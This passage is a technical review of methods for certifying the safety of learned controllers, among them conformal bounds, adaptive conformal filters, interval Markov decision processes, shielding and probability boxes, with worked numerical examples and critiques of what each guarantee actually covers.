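In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use conformal bounds to certify a learned policy. They train a neural network to predict the next state and apply it repeatedly to predict a trajectory. From 1,000 recorded trajectories, they compute a bound on the prediction error at each time step and use it to expand each predicted state into a set of states. The policy counts as verified from a given starting state if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

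The method therefore uses intervals again, but with widths that come from data. When each limit applies to a single state variable, the check only compares the ends of the intervals with the limits. For more complicated limits, Ma and colleagues point to (α,β)-CROWN, a successor to the CROWN method for bounding neural networks. Their boxes don't grow the way propagated boxes do, because the error at step 50 is measured directly at that step. It therefore includes the errors that actually accumulated, but no wrapping.

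The last part of the guarantee comes from 2,000 new starting states. If *v* is the share that passes the check, the probability that a whole trajectory is safe is at least

(*v* − √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2 · 2,000))) · (1 − *α*) · (1 − *δ*)

With the paper's values, *α* = 10% and *δ* = 5%, a policy that passes from all 2,000 states gets a guarantee of 83%, so about one trajectory in six could still fail. The formula also assumes that the error bound holds with 90% probability from every starting state, but conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states. Subtracting 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9 fixes this, and lowers the guarantee by less than half a percentage point when every state passes.

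Ma and colleagues also train the policy to be easy to verify, by penalising wide error bounds and predicted sets that come close to the limits. They tested this in seven simulated settings against five other safe-learning methods. With a pole balanced on a cart, their policy had a high safety guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the others had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. With drones, two of the other methods were verifiably safe for a long time, but only because their drones had learned to barely move. In some settings, other methods earned more reward but were much less safe. The union bound and the single score per trajectory usually gave nearly the same result, probably because the errors in these systems were about equally large at every step.

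Ma and colleagues report no run times. The policies trained for 60,000 to 9 million simulated time steps, beginning with random actions, and nothing prevented failures during training. The method certifies a finished policy, so it doesn't replace a filter that protects the machine while it learns.

### Adjusting the bound in flight

*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) uses a conformal bound in a filter that runs during learning. The filter uses a control barrier function *h* and allows an action if the predicted value of *h* at the next step is at least (1 − *γ*) times its current value plus a margin, where *γ* is a constant between 0 and 1. The margin is a quantile of the differences between earlier predictions of this safety condition and what happened.

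This method needs one interval for a single number instead of a box around the state, so the number of state variables doesn't affect it. The learned model is also fast because Zhou and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a fixed list of basis functions chosen to approximate its kernel closely.

Because errors in a changing system are not exchangeable, the filter adjusts its target after every step:

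*α*ₖ₊₁ = *α*ₖ + *η*(*α* − *e*ₖ)

Here *α* is the share of misses the engineer accepts, *η* is a step size, and *e*ₖ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. With *α* = 10% and *η* = 0.05, each miss lowers the target by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.5 points. Nine successes cancel one miss, so in the long run one step in ten is a miss, for any sequence of errors. Over 600 steps, the share of misses is within about 3 percentage points of 10%. This guarantee holds only if the margin may become infinite after a run of misses, and the filter rejects every action when it does.

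Zhou and colleagues state their guarantee as a probability of safety at each step, but the update rule by itself ensures only the long-run share of misses. Misses can still cluster, for instance in the first seconds of a dive. One miss need not cause a crash, since the barrier condition keeps some distance from the limit, but several in a row can use up that distance. The filter also checks only one step ahead. It needs observed errors to set its first margin, so the method starts with data that someone else collected safely.

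## How each guarantee fails, and methods that combine them

Two methods can start from the same error limits and give very different guarantees because they assume different things about how errors at successive steps are related. Suppose a vehicle's position error can change by up to 0.1 metres in either direction at each of 25 steps. Interval arithmetic adds these limits, which bounds the total change at ±2.5 metres.

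If the 25 errors are independent and uniformly distributed, they mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.29 metres, and about 99.9% of outcomes lie within 0.95 metres. The interval is then more than two and a half times as wide as it needs to be to cover 99.9% of flights, because it assumes the most harmful gust every time, and wind does not behave that way. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of worst-case reachable sets in general.

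But a badly calibrated sensor errs in the same direction at every step. If the error is one fixed, unknown bias, uniformly distributed over the same range, every total between −2.5 and 2.5 metres is equally likely. The interval of ±2.5 metres still holds, but the total exceeds 0.95 metres in either direction on 62% of flights. An engineer who assumed independence would expect that on one flight in a thousand.

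To tell independent errors from a fixed bias, the engineer has to compare successive errors within a flight. Independent errors change sign about half the time, and a fixed bias never changes sign. Collecting one error from each of many flights doesn't help, because the distribution is the same in both cases. Many real errors are a mixture, and the engineer can then use a worst-case bound for the bias and a probabilistic bound for the noise. If half the range is bias and half is independent noise, the bias contributes up to 1.25 metres and the noise stays within about 0.48 metres in 99.9% of flights, which gives a combined bound of ±1.73 metres.

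### One step or the whole run

A guarantee of 99% safety at each step can leave a much lower chance that a whole flight is safe. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing 600 without a violation is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.24%. Without independence, it could be anything from 0 to 99%. If one hidden fault causes all the violations, 99 flights in 100 may be completely safe. If no flight has more than one violation, every flight fails within 100 steps.

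An engineer can guarantee safety for a whole run by learning a bound that holds everywhere at once, as Koller and colleagues did, so that the risk of the bound being wrong counts only once. The engineer can also divide the allowed risk among the steps. Goodall proves that the risks allowed at each step add up. For a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, allowing a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps gives at least a 90% chance of staying safe for the whole run.

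That figure holds only if the tolerance for each step is right. Goodall sizes each ellipsoid using the Gaussian distribution of a single variable, but in 11 dimensions an ellipsoid of that size contains only about 76% of a Gaussian distribution, not 99.99%. The error matters much less when the filter checks a single limit, because only the margin in that direction counts. Other stated probabilities may also fail to cover all the variables together, so they are worth checking.

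A constant tolerance for failure at each step can't work for a machine that runs indefinitely because, as Fontanari and colleagues point out, a system that always faces some risk may be certain to fail eventually. Goodall shrinks the tolerance over time so that the sum stays finite. If the sum is 1% and the tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the step number, the tolerance at step 600 is about 1 in 59 million. No realistic amount of flight data can confirm a probability that small, so the claim rests entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Fontanari and colleagues instead compute the probability of reaching a target before failing, so the exposure to risk ends when the task is done.

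### Signs of failure in operation

If a measurement falls outside a worst-case box by more than the sensor's error, a bound, the model or the sensor is wrong. The controller should react before that happens if it can. In Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues' *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), the controller assumes an unknown force lies within two standard deviations of a Gaussian process's mean and computes a safe region on a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. After each measurement it calculates a reliability margin that is 1 at the centre of the bound, 0 at its edge and negative outside. When the margin falls to 0.1, the controller shrinks the safe region to the states it rates at least as safe as the current one, and keeps the machine inside that region until it has a new model. This works as long as the force bound still holds along the border of some smaller region.

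Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a real quadrotor, with a force bound one-tenth the size of that in their previous experiment. The quadrotor hit the ground twice in a one-minute flight without the check. When the check was active, the quadrotor retreated to the state computed to be safest and waited there for a new model.

A single miss may be normal for a probabilistic bound. A bound meant to hold with 99% probability at each step should miss about six times in 600 steps, and if the misses are independent, 13 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. But if the bound is meant to hold everywhere at once with 99% probability, one clear miss is already strong evidence against it.

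For a Gaussian process, the engineer can divide each new prediction error by its predicted standard deviation, including the measurement noise. About 5% of the results should exceed 2 in absolute value. If far more do, the kernel probably assumes too smooth a function or the noise setting is too low. With a fixed kernel, the controller won't correct this by itself. Goodall's filter allowed some violations early in training because its model was still badly calibrated.

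Data can also show that the norm bound *B* is too small, but never that it is large enough. By the earlier calculation, accurate measurements of 1 and −1 at two inputs with a kernel value of 0.9 between them rule out *B* = 2. When the data rule out *B*, the controller should stop exploring and return to its backup region while the engineer raises *B* or chooses a less smooth kernel, and recomputes the margins.

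Sampled models and ensembles fail when the real trajectory leaves the range of all the simulated ones. The engineer then needs a wider distribution or new training data, because more samples from the same distribution won't fix the problem. The assumed distribution is also probably wrong if real failures are much more frequent than the simulations predicted. For example, if simulations supported a failure rate of at most 1%, the probability of three or more failures in 50 real flights would be at most 1.4%.

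A conformal bound becomes outdated when the learner changes its policy. If the recorded flights rarely came near stall and the new policy often does, the recorded errors are too small to represent the new flights. If the new policy changes what happens in 15% of flights, a 90% bound may cover only 75% of all flights. The miss rate typically jumps after such a policy update, and the remedy is to record new flights under the new policy. Those flights also need protection, such as a temporarily wider margin. Small policy updates limit how far the coverage can fall between recordings.

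A filter that rejects every action is harder to spot because its safety record looks perfect. In Goodall's test with the hopping robot, the filter intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for survival, but the learned policy controlled nothing. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small region in which it was provably safe. To catch this failure, an engineer should record how often the filter intervenes as well as how often the machine violates a limit. Repeating some rejected checks with the uncertainty set to zero can help find the cause. If the actions pass, the bounds are too wide, and more data may help. If they still fail, the problem is more likely the backup controller.

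### Learned bounds in an interval calculation

The mixed-monotone method can use bounds learned from data. In *An Optimistic Approach to Cost-Aware Predictive Control*, Cao, Bloch and Coogan (2025) use a Gaussian process to learn an unknown force, such as wind. At each moment, their program finds the lowest and highest force that the confidence bounds allow anywhere in the current box. It inserts these two values into the doubled equations, which then give the boxes as before.

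Suppose a boat drifts with a current that the model estimates at 0.5 metres per second, plus or minus 0.2. After five seconds, the boat has drifted between 1.5 and 3.5 metres. If the box of possible positions reaches water with few measurements, where the margin grows to 0.6, its leading edge moves at 1.1 metres per second from then on.

Like the guarantee for Koller's ellipsoids, this guarantee covers the whole run. It holds with probability at least 1 − *η* even if errors don't cancel, so a steady current can't invalidate it. The controller accepts exploratory plans by the same rule as SafeMPC, but uses boxes instead of ellipsoids. In a simulation, a motorboat explored the current near one bank until the controller found a plan that was safe all the way across, between several rocks.

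The theorem requires wide margins, about 13 standard deviations with six state variables, 100 measurements, *η* = 1% and all the constants for the region's size and the function's steepness set to 1. It also requires a grid with about 160,000 points along each axis to find the extreme forces. The program instead samples points in the box and checks the boxes only at selected moments, so the tested controller is less strict than the one in the proof. Each sampled point needs its own Gaussian-process variance, which takes far more computation than the doubled equations.

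Cao and colleagues also let the planner narrow the bounds to save energy. In 113 simulated flights through random wind, without obstacles, the average cost was 141 with 99% confidence. It was 145 when the planner could lower confidence to 50%, 124 when it could go down to 20%, and 140 when it could go down to 1%. The 20% setting had the lowest average cost of the seven tested, but costs varied so much between flights that its advantage may be due to chance. These lower percentages also describe the bound at a single point, so the bound is less likely to hold along a whole path.

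### Markov decision processes with interval probabilities

A box doesn't distinguish likely states from unlikely ones. A *Markov decision process* does, by giving the probability of each next state for every state and action. In an *interval Markov decision process*, these probabilities are themselves uncertain, and each has a lower and an upper bound. For example, an action might have three possible outcomes:

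| Next state | Probability | Chance of failure from there |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 70% to 90% | 0% |
| Near a limit | 5% to 30% | 20% |
| Fatal | 1% to 10% | 100% |

To find the worst case, a program first gives every outcome its lower bound, which uses up 76% of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 24% to the most harmful outcomes first. This gives 10% for the fatal state, 20% for the state near a limit and 70% for normal flight, so the chance of failure is 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 14%. Assigning the remainder to the safest outcomes first gives a 2.8% chance of failure. If the highest acceptable chance of failure is 10%, a cautious filter rejects the action and an optimistic one allows it. For longer plans, the program repeats this calculation backwards from the last step. It lets the probabilities change at every step, even if they are fixed in reality, which makes the result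 more conservative.

The bounds can come from counting transitions, but with continuous states the engineer must also allow for differences within each tile. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) use known Lipschitz constants to expand each measured next state into a box that covers the next states from every starting point in the tile. For each interval along an axis, they count how many boxes lie entirely inside it and how many touch it. If 80 of 100 boxes lie inside and 95 touch, the observed range is 80% to 95%, which they then widen to allow for sampling error. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar Lipschitz method for nonlinear systems. For linear systems, the equations determine which transitions are possible, and the data are needed only to estimate how likely the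 disturbances are.

The memory needed to store transition bounds grows quickly with the number of tiles. The elevator task has 390,625 tiles and four deflections, so storing bounds on every possible transition would take 1.2 trillion numbers, or almost ten terabytes. Nazeri and colleagues store the probabilities for each state variable separately, which would reduce this to 2.5 gigabytes. In their own tests, on systems with up to four state variables, their method used up to 23 times less memory than an earlier one and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. The method requires the noise in each variable to be independent of the noise in the others, so a gust that disturbs both pitch and angle of attack would violate its assumptions.

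Collecting enough data is a bigger obstacle than memory. In the elevator task, it would take about 2,200 samples for every tile and deflection to show with 95% overall confidence that an unobserved move along one variable has a probability below 1%. Collecting all of these samples at ten a second would take 11 years of flying.

The model also takes too long to solve at every decision. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) reports that its largest test model took 1,235 and 6,865 seconds to solve with two older programs, and 30 seconds with new software on a graphics processor. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes models with tighter bounds, but they need even more memory and computation because they also track groups of states.

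### Interval probabilities in a learning controller

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that learns its intervals while the agent trains. The filter starts with information about which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and it updates its intervals every 1,000 episodes. At first it rates every action as too dangerous, so it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The agent also takes a random, unfiltered action in 5% of its steps, because otherwise it might never learn that a rejected action is safe. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but an aircraft making ten decisions a second would take an unfiltered action every two seconds on average.

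The filter limits risk over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon, and doesn't count risk the agent has already taken. In one test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the risky road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe. In another test, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well. Increasing the horizon from six steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

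Cautious intervals can also keep an agent on a mediocre route. In a simulated aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the filter's limit was 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that familiar states have narrow intervals and therefore look safer than unexplored ones, even if a better route exists. Their default intervals have no statistical guarantee. A version with a guarantee needed more data, and its intervals sometimes stayed too wide.

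*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of forgotten risk by giving the agent a *violation budget* for the whole run. After each action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst allowed probabilities, must not exceed the agent's current budget. Suppose the current budget is 5%, and an action leads to a difficult state with a probability of at most 20% and otherwise to an easy one. The agent can assign 15% to the difficult state and 2.5% to the easy one, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. If the difficult state carries a 30% risk even with the best actions, no assignment works, because that state alone would use 0.2 × 30% = 6%.

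Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy their filter allows stays within the safety budget if the intervals contain the true probabilities. To get the intervals, they sampled every state and action in a simulator, including the dangerous ones. They compared the filter with one that treats estimated probabilities as exact, which often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when it had few samples. The interval filter met the requirement, although they could not build one when they had too few samples. Each result comes from only 15 test episodes in each of three repetitions, so the proof is better evidence than the measured safety rates.

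### Probability boxes

A *probability box* bounds a distribution by giving, for every value, a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the uncertain quantity is no larger than that value. Suppose vertical gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, but their average is known only to lie between −1 and 1. The probability of a gust above 5 metres per second is then between 0.13% and 2.3%. The interval from −1 to 1 represents what the engineer doesn't know about the average, and the normal distribution represents the variation between gusts.

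Probability boxes can also handle unknown dependence. Suppose each error in the 25-step example is uniform but nobody knows how the errors are related. They could cancel exactly in every flight, or they could all be positive in half the flights and all negative in the other half, with sizes that always add up to 1.25 metres. The probability that the total error exceeds 0.95 metres in either direction can therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, so the fixed bias is not the worst case. The table gives the limit that at least 99.9% of outcomes stay within under different assumptions.

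| What the engineer knows about the 25 errors | Limit on the total |
|---|---|
| Only the range of each error | ±2.5 m |
| Each is uniform, dependence unknown | ±2.499 m |
| Independent with mean zero, shape unknown | ±1.95 m |
| Independent and uniform | ±0.95 m |

Knowing each error's exact distribution barely helps if how the errors depend on each other is unknown. Most of the reduction comes from assuming the errors are independent, so that assumption needs the most careful testing.

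To add two independent quantities, a program can cut each probability box into, say, 100 pieces and combine every pair with interval arithmetic. It then condenses the 10,000 results back into 100 pieces, rounding outward so the bounds remain valid. Adding up all 25 errors takes 240,000 interval additions, which a controller can easily do in time. But a probability box describes only one quantity. Four related state variables with 100 pieces each would need 100 million combinations, and treating them separately would lose the relations between them, as with ordinary intervals.
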